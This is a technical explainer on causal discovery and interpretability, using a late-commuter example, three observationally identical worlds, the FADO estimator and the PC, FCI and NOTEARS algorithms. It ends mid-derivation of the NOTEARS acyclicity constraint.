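# Causal Structure Learning Among Inputs and Outputs in Neural Network Interpretability

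## Causal graphs and neural network predictors

Causal structure learning, or causal discovery, is the inference of a causal graph from data. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Neural network interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Causal structure learning is relevant to interpretability because a network can predict an outcome accurately from its inputs without showing which inputs cause the outcome, or what would happen if one of them were changed. Researchers have tried to learn this causal structure in several ways. Some learn a graph among the inputs and use it to explain predictions, some include the network's output in the graph, and some fit graphs to quantities inside the network. These graphs look similar but often describe different systems, which causes a good deal of confusion.

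A trained network is a function that takes inputs X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) and returns a prediction Ŷ = f(X). Training adjusts the numerical parameters of f until Ŷ is close to the recorded values of an outcome Y on a large set of examples. Y and Ŷ are different variables with different causes, though they are easy to confuse because training brings their values close together. Y is something that happens in the world, while Ŷ is a number computed by a program and can change only through the inputs or the program. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) insist on the same distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they treat the output as part of the technical system rather than a property of the external world.

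### The late commuter

Take a commuter who is sometimes late for work, and five yes-or-no facts about each morning: rain (R), carrying an umbrella (U), heavy traffic (T), oversleeping (S) and lateness (Y). Suppose the world works like this:

```
R = N_R                    rain on half of all mornings
U = u(R, N_U)              umbrella on 90% of wet mornings, 10% of dry ones
T = t(R, N_T)              heavy traffic on 80% of wet mornings, 20% of dry ones
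S = N_S                    oversleeping on 20% of mornings, wet or dry
Y = 1 if T = 1 or S = 1    late if there is heavy traffic, or oversleeping, or both
```

The N's are mutually independent noise terms that stand for everything the equations leave out. The equation for lateness has no noise term. A system of this kind is a structural causal model (SCM). Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, lists its four parts: the outside variables (here the noise terms), the inside variables (here the five facts), an equation for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. The causal graph has an arrow into each inside variable from every other inside variable in its equation, which gives R → U, R → T, T → Y and S → Y. No path of arrows leads back to its start, so this is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

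An arrow stands for direct causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph. If the graph omits traffic, rain becomes a direct cause of lateness. The graph is causal, rather than a summary of correlations, because each arrow predicts the result of an experiment. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes this experiment. With every other variable held fixed, forcing the variable at the arrow's tail to vary makes the variable at its head vary too, but forcing the head to vary does not change the tail. For example, if the commuter gets up on time, closing a lane makes the commuter late, but detaining the commuter at home does not affect the traffic.

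Forcing a variable in this way is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) he defines it as surgery on the equations: delete the one for X, put the constant x in its place, and leave the rest alone. So do(U = 1) means handing the commuter an umbrella every morning whatever the weather, which cuts the arrow from R to U. The average causal effect of one value as against another is the difference between the two averages that result:

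E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x′)]

For traffic it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because the commuter is always late in heavy traffic, and in light traffic is late only on the 20% of mornings with oversleeping. For the umbrella it is zero, because the commuter is late on 60% of mornings with or without the handout.

In observational data, however, the commuter is late on 79.2% of mornings with an umbrella and 40.8% of mornings without one. A randomised trial closes this gap because a coin flip decides whether the commuter carries an umbrella, which removes the arrow from rain to umbrella. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove more generally that, under random assignment, a variable is associated with the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it, provided that the trial covers every value in question and that assigning a value produces the same outcome as setting it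 would.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The umbrella figures are misleading because rain is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. Rain makes the commuter more likely to carry an umbrella and, through traffic, more likely to be late. We can correct for this by conditioning on rain, which means comparing only mornings with the same weather. The commuter is late on 84% of wet mornings and 36% of dry mornings, with or without an umbrella.

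Traffic is a mediator between rain and lateness, a variable through which the one affects the other. Conditioning on a mediator also makes an association disappear, but this time the association was the causal effect itself. Here are the late mornings out of 1,000:

| | Wet mornings | Dry mornings |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 420 of 500 (84%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Heavy traffic | 400 of 400 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
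| Light traffic | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Rain raises the chance of lateness by 48 percentage points, so the commuter would be late less often in a drier town. The two lower rows alone could suggest that rain has no effect, because the weather doesn't improve the prediction once the traffic is known. Raskutti and colleagues give the simplest form of this case, a chain X → M → Y in which X doesn't help predict Y once M is known, even though changing X changes Y.

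Lateness itself is a collider, a variable on which two arrows meet: T → Y ← S. Colliders work the other way round. Traffic and oversleeping have nothing to do with each other in this world, and conditioning on lateness ties them together. The table counts mornings of oversleeping:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All mornings | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Late mornings only | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

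If heavy traffic and oversleeping are the only things that make a commuter late, then a commuter who was late on clear roads must have overslept. An employer who records only late arrivals would therefore find that heavy traffic is associated with getting up on time. This is why "control for everything you have measured" is bad advice. Controlling for a confounder removes a spurious association, but controlling for a mediator hides a real effect, and controlling for a collider, such as lateness in this example, creates a spurious association. Telling which of these has happened requires a causal graph as well as the data.

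### The Markov and faithfulness assumptions

Two assumptions connect the arrows to the statistics. The Markov assumption is that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once its direct causes are given. Write Pa(V) for the direct causes, or parents, of V, and ⊥ for "is independent of". Then for every variable Vᵢ

Vᵢ ⊥ (variables that Vᵢ does not affect) | Pa(Vᵢ)

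or, equivalently, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Vᵢ | Pa(Vᵢ))

For the commuter this is P(R) · P(S) · P(U | R) · P(T | R) · P(Y | T, S). This product requires ten probabilities, compared with 31 for five yes-or-no variables with no structure.

The assumption can fail when the graph leaves something out. If rain is removed, umbrellas and traffic are still correlated, but the graph has no arrow or common cause to explain why. The condition that no common cause is missing is called causal sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another failure, in which the graph includes the common cause but represents it too coarsely. If umbrellas and traffic both depend on how hard it rains, a variable that records only "wet" or "dry" will leave some association between them unexplained. This matters for graphs over human labels, which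 tend to be coarse.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption: the data contain no independences beyond those the graph requires. To put this in symbols one needs a rule for reading independences off a graph. A set of variables C blocks a path if some non-collider on the path is in C, or if some collider on it is outside C along with everything that collider affects. When C blocks every path between A and B, C is said to d-separate them. Then:

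- Markov: if C d-separates A and B in the graph, then A ⊥ B | C in the data.
- Faithfulness: if A ⊥ B | C in the data, then C d-separates A and B in the graph.

Discovery algorithms based on independence tests assume faithfulness whenever they delete an arrow, and it is the more fragile of the two assumptions. In a modified version of the story, the sound of rain on the window always wakes the commuter, who oversleeps on three out of four dry mornings. The commuter is now late on 80% of wet mornings, always because of traffic. On dry mornings, traffic causes lateness 20% of the time and oversleeping when the roads are clear causes it another 60%, for the same total of 80%. Rain affects lateness through both traffic and oversleeping, but the two effects cancel, so rain and lateness are statistically independent.

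The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that, in linear models, the parameter values producing exact cancellation have measure zero, so a random draw of parameters would practically never hit them. But in a finite sample a near-cancellation looks just like an exact one, and systems built to hold a quantity steady, such as thermostats, cancel influences by design. A cause can also be independent of its effect without two routes cancelling. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that equals 1 when the coins differ. Each coin alone is independent of the outcome, so an algorithm that deleted an arrow at every independence would delete both arrows, even though the coins together determine the outcome.

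### Three graphs

The commuter's employer now has a neural network with two inputs, an umbrella sensor at the front door and a log from the alarm clock, trained to be as accurate as those inputs allow. Its output Ŷ is 1 if the commuter overslept. Otherwise, Ŷ is 0.74 with an umbrella and 0.26 without, which are the true chances of heavy traffic in those two cases. At least three causal graphs could arguably be called "the" graph of this situation.

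The first graph, drawn above, is the graph of the world. It includes X and Y but not Ŷ. Its arrows describe what happens to the commuter, and researchers can test one by intervening on the commuter's mornings, for example by handing out umbrellas at random or closing a lane. Janzing and colleagues note that arrows may also run from the outcome to an input. If the employer added "sent an apologetic text message" to the inputs, the network would rely heavily on it, and the arrow would run from lateness to the message.

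The second is the graph of the model's computation. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and Ŷ, an activation being a number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write it layer by layer:

a⁽⁰⁾ = x, then a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l up to the last, L, whose activations are the output

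An arrow in the computation graph means that one number enters the calculation of another and can change it. One can test this by overwriting the first number, running the rest of the program as usual and checking the second, without changing the real object that the numbers describe. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true feature and the value given to the algorithm. One can then set some inputs by hand and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without knowing anything about cause and effect outside the computer. Setting the umbrella input to 1 gives an average prediction of 0.792, and setting it to 0 gives 0.408, so the input has an average causal effect of 0.384 on the prediction Ŷ.

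Researchers have all the equations for this second graph and can run any intervention on it, but observation alone can still mislead them. Suppose the first layer has two activations that both rise with the umbrella input, and only one of them feeds into Ŷ. In recorded runs, both rise and fall with the prediction. Overwriting the one that doesn't feed into Ŷ leaves the prediction unchanged, because the two were correlated only through the umbrella input, a confounder that affects both. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models, where an activation may predict whether a model refuses a request only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. The graph's size is the other difficulty. Karimi observes that people cannot follow billions of low-level variables, so someone has to group them into larger ones.

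Most explanations that users of a network see are attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes attribution methods as tracing a prediction back to individual inputs with gradients. Attributions can also be computed with Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing up a total. A high score for the umbrella would be correct about the employer's network, but it would not be a reason to leave the umbrella at home.

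The third graph mixes the two systems. It joins concepts, meaning variables a person can name, to the prediction Ŷ. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose such a graph for image classifiers, with concepts like wing shape on one side and the classifier's output on the other. An arrow from a concept to Ŷ means that changing the concept in the scene, and letting the input change accordingly, would change the prediction. For the commuter the mixed graph contains R → U → Ŷ. Rain is not an input to the network, and it still moves the prediction, because it moves the umbrella. The average causal effects come out as follows:

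| Graph | Effect of umbrella | Effect of rain |
|---|---|---|
| World (on Y) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Computation (on Ŷ) | 0.384 | not in the graph |
| Mixed (on Ŷ) | 0.384 | 0.307 |

These entries don't contradict each other, because "Does rain matter?" has no answer until someone specifies the system and the variable that rain might affect.

The mixed graph needs more care than the other two. Sani and colleagues rule out arrows from Ŷ to the concepts, which is safe for a photograph that existed before the classifier ran but would not be if the commuter read the forecast and set a second alarm. They also stress that the graph is a deliberately coarse approximation, since the network computes Ŷ from pixels and the list of concepts will usually miss some that matter. Concepts that determine one another exactly cause trouble for most learning algorithms, because one never changes without the other in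 the data.

Testing an arrow in this graph requires changing the concept while holding fixed everything except its effects. Sani and colleagues describe two cases that come close. In one, researchers compared pictures of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting changed how likely a commercial network was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", then labelled it "monocular" after someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige. The first comparison is close to a controlled experiment. The second is suggestive, but a crude edit changes edges and textures as well as skin colour, and the network may have responded to those.

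## Why a model of input-to-output prediction does not settle cause and effect

The commuter's story came with its causal graph. Most people who train a network have no graph, only a table of past cases and a function that predicts well from it, and it is tempting to read the causes off the function. The argument against doing so is short:

1. Training fits the distribution of the outcome Y given the inputs X.
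2. Different causal graphs can produce the same distribution.
3. Those graphs can disagree about what an intervention would do.
4. So the fitted function cannot show which graph is true.

Training fits this distribution because of what it minimises. A common choice is the average squared error. If m(x) stands for the average outcome among cases with inputs x, then for any function f

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

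Only the last term depends on f, and it is zero when f = m. A flexible network with enough data therefore ends up close to m, whatever process produced the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning (training on examples with recorded outcomes) at the bottom of Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy. The function m belongs to this lowest level, seeing, which concerns how often Y occurs among cases with X = x. The second level, doing, concerns how often Y would occur if someone set X to x, and the third, imagining, concerns what would have happened in a particular case had X been different.

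### Three worlds with the same best predictor

The three worlds below each have two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and their variance is 1 unless stated otherwise.

```
World A: X₁ → Y → X₂
    X₁ = N₁
    Y  = X₁ + N_Y
    X₂ = Y + N₂

World B: X₁ → X₂, and both affect Y
    X₁ = N₁
    X₂ = X₁ + N₂                (N₂ has variance 2)
    Y  = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + N_Y      (N_Y has variance 1/2)

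World C: X₂ → X₁, and both affect Y
    X₂ = N₂                     (N₂ has variance 3)
    X₁ = X₂/3 + N₁              (N₁ has variance 2/3)
    Y  = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + N_Y      (N_Y has variance 1/2)
```

In World A, X₂ is a symptom of the outcome, as a fever is a symptom of an infection, but in the other two worlds X₂ is a cause of the outcome.

Variances and covariances describe variables like these completely (a covariance measures how far two variables move together). In World A each equation adds one unit of variance, so X₁, Y and X₂ have variances 1, 2 and 3, and

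Cov(X₁, Y) = 1, Cov(X₁, X₂) = 1, Cov(X₂, Y) = 2

World B gives the same variances and covariances. The variance of X₂ is 1 + 2 = 3, and its covariance with X₁ is 1. The covariances with Y are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for X₁ and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for X₂, and the variance of Y is (1 + 3 + 2)/4 + 1/2 = 2. In World C, the covariance of the inputs is 3/3 = 1 and the variance of X₁ is 3/9 + 2/3 = 1. Its equation for Y is the same as World B's, so the other variances and covariances also match. No number of observations could therefore distinguish the three worlds.

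The best predictor has the form b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, and its errors must be uncorrelated with both inputs. That requires

b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ + 3b₂ = 2

so b₁ = b₂ = 1/2 in every world. The interventions, worked out from each world's equations, give different answers:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor of Y | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
| Y under do(X₁ = x) | x + N_Y | x + N₂/2 + N_Y | x/2 + N₂/2 + N_Y |
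| Effect on Y of one more unit of X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y under do(X₂ = x) | N₁ + N_Y | x/2 + N₁/2 + N_Y | 2x/3 + N₁/2 + N_Y |
| Effect on Y of one more unit of X₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If we read the coefficients as effects, we would expect each input to have an effect of 1/2. This is correct for X₂ in World B and for X₁ in World C, but it isn't correct for both inputs in any world. In Worlds B and C, each coefficient is the effect of one input with the other held fixed. In World A, the coefficients lack even this causal meaning, and we can't tell from the predictor whether it came from World A.

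A larger network would only approximate the same function more closely. Attribution scores don't help either, because any score computed from the function and the distribution of the inputs is the same in all three worlds. An experiment that randomises X₂ would distinguish all three, but randomising X₁ would not distinguish A from B. Knowing which variable came first would also be enough here, but only because these worlds have no hidden common causes.

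In all three worlds, X₁ and X₂ are independent among cases with the same Y. World A's graph requires this, but in Worlds B and C it is a coincidence that occurs only because the numbers cancel exactly. A discovery algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore reject B and C, but it would still be left with an equivalence class of three graphs: World A, the reversed chain X₂ → Y → X₁, and the fork X₁ ← Y → X₂. One more unit of X₁ changes Y by 1 in World A and by 0 in the other two graphs, while one more unit of X₂ changes Y by 2/3 in the reversed chain and by 0 in the other two. Almost any small change to World B's numbers also removes the coincidence, and a version of World C still matches the altered World B.

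### How general the problem is

The three hand-picked worlds are typical, as Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model as an SCM whose equations are neural networks, and show that such models can reproduce any SCM over finitely many discrete variables at all three levels of the hierarchy. But they also show that, except for a set of SCMs of measure zero, fitting the observational data does not force a neural causal model to get interventions right. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) concludes from this that, without causal assumptions, no formula applied to the observed distribution recovers the effects of interventions in general.

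Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, point out that observational data determine every model in the class with linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. If hidden common causes are possible and nothing else is known, observational data determine none. A long enough table could therefore separate the three worlds if the noise were non-Gaussian. But Ibeling and Icard also prove that assumptions strong enough to guarantee causal conclusions cannot be verified statistically, so they have to come from somewhere other than the data they are used to interpret.

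This problem is different from having too little data, though the two often occur together. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give a good example of both. They simulated 10,000 software customers, trained boosted decision trees (not a neural network) to predict who would renew a subscription, and applied SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values. Customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, although in the simulation reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one makes it less likely. Need for the product is a hidden confounder, because customers who need it more report more bugs and also renew more. For the same reason, the model associated discounts with fewer renewals, although their true effect was slightly positive.

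Advertising spending, whose true effect was zero, also got a positive score, but here the confounders were in the table. Spending depended on monthly usage and on the time since the last upgrade, both of which affect renewal. Because training favoured simple models, the model used spending as a summary of the two. More data should fix this error, since spending adds nothing once a model has learned to use those two variables, but it would not fix the bug-report error. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) suggests that finding the true structure and predicting well may hardly differ when data are unlimited. If "structure" means causal structure, the bug reports and the three worlds are counterexamples.

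The predictor did get one effect right, that of the regional economy, which was independent of the other inputs and of the hidden variables. Randomisation creates roughly this kind of independence. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) similarly concludes that, when choosing between statistical models, better prediction indicates a better explanation only if the candidates are already sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure.

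### FADO: learning effects from simulated worlds

If causal conclusions need assumptions, one option is to build the assumptions into a simulator and train a network on its output. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, did this. Their network takes a table of observations and estimates what they call the feature intervention effect of each input:

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

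Here each input is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the final score τᵢ is Δᵢ divided by the standard deviation of Y. FADO does not return a graph, but its scores describe the world because they concern Y rather than any model's prediction.

For training, Flaxman and colleagues drew random SCMs from 11 families, including linear and nonlinear equations, small random neural networks and systems with hidden confounders. They simulated a table of 512 rows from each SCM and computed the true effects by intervening in the simulator. For linear systems, the formula (I − B)⁻¹, where B is the matrix of direct effects, adds up the effects along every route. For X₁ in World B, the sum is 1/2 directly plus 1/2 through X₂. The network received only the tables as input and learned to output the effects over 150,000 training steps.

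Flaxman and colleagues then tried it on five small causal patterns, or motifs, with 50 random versions of each. The table gives average scores, with those of SHAP and of ordinary regression on all the inputs:

| Motif | Input scored | True effect | FADO | SHAP | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause, X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.34 |
| Observed confounder, X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
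| Mediator, X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mediator, X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Consequence, Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| Collider, X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.64 |

SHAP gives a direct cause and a consequence the same score, 0.52, because they are equally useful for prediction. It also nearly misses the cause that works through a mediator. FADO correctly identifies which of the six inputs have an effect, but it underestimates the size of the real effects, by about half in two cases, so Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking inputs rather than measuring effects.

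They also tested FADO on 500 fresh SCMs of each of several kinds. These are the correlations between estimated and true effects for systems with five inputs:

| Kind of system | FADO | Best causal discovery method | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Random neural network | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
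| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Mixed yes-or-no and numerical inputs | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

These scores are high, but the test systems come from the same kinds of simulator as the training systems. The scores drop with Gaussian noise and with hidden confounders, as theory predicts. In a separate test with more varied noise, the correlation fell from 0.95 for linear systems to 0.74 for those with a hidden confounder, and the average error on inputs with no effect rose from 0.02 to 0.17.

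FADO did worse on real data than in simulation. In one dataset, a retailer had e-mailed an advertisement for men's clothing to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added decoy columns, including an "outcome leak", a noisy copy of the outcome. SHAP ranked the leak first by a wide margin, and FADO also gave it a score of +1.03, although its true effect is zero. FADO gave the e-mail a score of −0.01, although the experiment put its effect at +0.22. The leak has the same causal structure as the consequence motif, which FADO had handled perfectly in simulation. On a laboratory light tunnel with measured effects, FADO gave 0.92 to an infrared sensor that affects nothing, a higher score than it gave any of the controls that change the light. FADO's uncertainty estimates did flag the tunnel's misleading sensors.

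The most favourable real-world result is a correlation of 0.85 between FADO's estimates and the measured treatment effects in 124 randomised trials. But in a randomised trial, the association between treatment and outcome matches the causal effect, so this result is little evidence of whether FADO can distinguish causation from association.

Flaxman and colleagues state that when the data cannot settle the effects, a perfectly trained FADO would output the average effect over all the SCMs that fit the table, weighted by how common each is in the simulator. Their example has two variables with Gaussian noise and a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is 0. If the simulator produces both equally often, FADO outputs 0.6, which is wrong either way, with a squared error of 0.36. No method can guarantee a smaller error from such data, because it must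 give the same answer in both worlds, and the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error. Averaging Worlds A, B and C with equal weights gives effects of 5/6 for X₁ and 7/18 for X₂, which are not the true effects in any of them. The weights are causal assumptions, and a user who sees only the output cannot easily tell how much of an estimate comes from the table and how much from the simulator.

### Is a true causal model necessary for explanation?

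Karimi makes a much stronger claim than that prediction can mislead. He argues that the true SCM is both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI systems. His theorems concern six questions:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make a particular decision?
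- Why would the decision have differed with a different input?

He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it coincides exactly with the answer that the true SCM gives.

The true SCM is sufficient because anyone who has it can compute the distribution of its variables, the result of every intervention and the answer to every what-if question about a particular case. Those answers may still not explain anything to a person. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, object that the equations of a complete SCM are often too intricate for people to use as an explanation. Karimi concedes much of this in the point about grouping low-level variables.

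The necessity theorem says that any model which differs from the true SCM, in an equation or in the distribution of its noise, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. Karimi assumes beforehand that the six questions separate any two SCMs, meaning that two different SCMs always disagree on at least one of them. With that assumption the proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose a model M′ differs from the true model M.
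2. By assumption, M′ and M disagree on at least one of the six questions.
3. By definition, M's answer is the correct one, so M′ is wrong on that question.

The proof derives necessity from the definition and the assumption alone, without considering what explanations are for or what people want from them. Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are a tautology and rejects it. He compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers rarely have but can still use as a standard. The comparison isn't quite right, because one can define classification error without mentioning the Bayes classifier and then prove that this classifier has the least error. Karimi uses the true SCM to define a correct answer, so its perfect score follows from the definition.

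The assumption also needs some revision. Suppose one model is Y = X + N, where N has variance 1, and another is Y = X + 2N, where N has variance 1/4. Their equations and noise distributions differ, but they give the same answers to every observational, interventional and what-if question about X and Y. They differ in their "underlying factors" only if that term includes the units of the noise. Xia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting SCMs that match on all three levels as one, and Karimi could do the same.

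A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers all six questions at once, while most people ask only one. Someone who only wants to know the effect of X₁ on Y doesn't need to tell World A from World B, because the answer is 1 in both. Flaxman and colleagues rely on the same fact when they point out that identifying the effects of the inputs requires less than identifying the whole graph. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge people need depends on their aim. This concession is more plausible than the theorem, and most of his practical advice still holds if we accept it. People who want to intervene on the world do need causal assumptions and should state them.

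### Asking only what the model does

The main reply to the underdetermination argument is that it concerns the real outcome Y, while many people who ask for an explanation want one of the model's prediction Ŷ. Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020), in *Causality Learning*, criticized traditional interpretable machine learning for studying association instead of causation. That criticism is fair when someone uses attributions to decide how to change the world, but less fair when someone changes a program's input and records the output. This is an experiment on the program, and as Janzing and colleagues point out, it requires no causal knowledge of the outside world.

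In the three worlds, the function Ŷ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 fully determines how the inputs affect the prediction. Adding one to the first input raises the prediction by 1/2, whichever world supplied the training data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's program uses an applicant's postcode needs the program, and a causal graph of the housing market would add nothing. In his proof that nobody can say how a model turns inputs into outputs without the true SCM, Karimi lists hidden confounders and reverse causation as obstacles. These are obstacles to learning what affects Y, but not what affects Ŷ, because anyone who can run the program can set its inputs at will, and the prediction cannot affect inputs that the program has already received.

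The reply works only for questions about changing the model's inputs directly. Suppose Y measures, on some scale, whether an applicant will repay a loan, Ŷ is the lender's score, and the applicant asks what to change to get a better score. The applicant will change something in life rather than edit an input, and the other input may change as a result. In Worlds A and B, raising X₁ by one unit also raises X₂ by one unit, so the score rises by 1. In World C, X₂ stays the same and the score rises by 1/2. The applicant cannot work out from the function alone which increase to expect. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of the model should count such indirect changes. World A also creates a problem for the lender, because an applicant who raises X₂ by one unit gains half a point of score but becomes no more likely to repay.

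## How a causal graph is learned from data

The loan applicant needs a causal graph of the inputs to work out how raising one would change the other. An expert can draw the graph, or a causal discovery algorithm can estimate it from a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. The graph describes the system that produced the table. Income and repayment come from events in the world, but the lender's score comes from the lender's program, so a graph that includes the score partly describes that program.

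### The PC algorithm

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest discovery algorithms. It assumes the Markov and faithfulness conditions and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, two variables have an arrow between them exactly when they remain dependent whatever set of the other variables is conditioned on.

Suppose the commuter's table records traffic (T), oversleeping (S), lateness (Y) and an apologetic text message (M), which the commuter usually sends when late. The true graph is T → Y ← S with Y → M. The story needs one change, which is that an occasional flat tyre now also makes the commuter late. Otherwise traffic and oversleeping would determine lateness exactly. Lateness would then add no information about the message once both were known, and PC would delete a true arrow. With the flat tyre, PC runs as follows:

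1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Traffic and oversleeping are, so T – S goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs again, conditioning on one neighbouring variable. Once we know whether the commuter was late, neither traffic nor oversleeping helps to predict the message, so T – M and S – M go.
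4. Condition on two neighbouring variables. This deletes nothing more, and T – Y, S – Y and Y – M remain.
5. Look for colliders. T and S are both joined to Y but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on Y. If Y were a mediator or a common cause, they would have been associated until PC conditioned on it. So the arrows must meet at Y: T → Y ← S.
6. Orient what is left. An arrow M → Y would make Y a collider between T and M, but it was conditioning on Y that made T and M independent. So the arrow is Y → M.

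This graph has the same shape as the one in Glymour and colleagues' worked example. They say that PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if the graph has few edges.

PC recovers every arrow here only because the graph contains a collider. On umbrella, rain and traffic (U ← R → T), it deletes U – T after conditioning on rain, finds no collider and returns U – R – T without arrowheads. This output represents an equivalence class of three graphs, the true fork and the chains U → R → T and T → R → U. We know that umbrellas don't cause rain, but independence tests can't show it. In general, two DAGs are in the same class when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an edge. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) also looks for an equivalence class, but it does so by scoring whole classes on how well they fit the data.

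### Hidden confounders and FCI

Now suppose the table leaves out rain but records whether the commuter has lost the umbrella (L) and whether there are roadworks (K). The true graph is L → U ← R → T ← K, with R hidden. Umbrella and traffic remain associated whichever recorded variables we condition on. L is independent of traffic, so PC's collider rule puts an arrowhead at U on the edge U – T. K is independent of the umbrella, so the same rule puts another arrowhead at T.

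*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) calls this an orientation conflict. Some versions of PC let the later arrow overwrite the earlier one, which makes the learned graph depend on the order of the columns in the data.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) keeps both arrowheads and returns L ∘→ U ↔ T ←∘ K. It begins with a circle at both ends of every edge, and replaces a circle only when the independences settle what belongs there. The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG). Its edges read as follows, in line with the definitions that Sani and colleagues use:

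| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A affects B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | A and B have a hidden common cause, and neither affects the other |
| A ∘→ B | B does not affect A; either A affects B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A ∘–∘ B | The data settle neither end |
| No edge | Some set of measured variables makes A and B independent |

For the four lateness columns, FCI returns T ∘→ Y ←∘ S and Y → M. Traffic and lateness may merely share a hidden cause, but FCI can rule out a hidden common cause of lateness and the message. Such a cause would make traffic and the message associated among mornings with the same lateness, and the data show no such association.

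FCI also needs a second round of edge removal because, when there are hidden variables, the set that separates two variables may include variables not directly connected to either. This round is the slowest part of the algorithm, according to *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, and a faster variant skips it.

### NOTEARS and DAGMA

There are 543 possible DAGs on four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, so trying them all is hopeless. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem for standard numerical optimisers. Their method, NOTEARS, collects the direct effects in a matrix W, where wᵢⱼ is the effect of variable i on variable j. In its linear form it minimises

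F(W) = (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|, subject to h(W) = 0

Here X is the table with its n rows. The first term measures the squared error from predicting each column from the others, and the second pushes weak effects to zero. The constraint keeps out cycles:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp(A) is the sum I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, tr adds up the diagonal, and d is the number of variables. With two variables, where a is the effect of the first on the second and b the effect of the second on the first,

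```
W = [ 0  a ]     W∘W = [ 0   a² ]     (W∘W)² = [ a²b²   0   ]
    [ b  0 ]           [ b²  0  ]              [  0    a²b² ]
```

Odd powers of W∘W have zeros on the diagonal, so only the even powers count:

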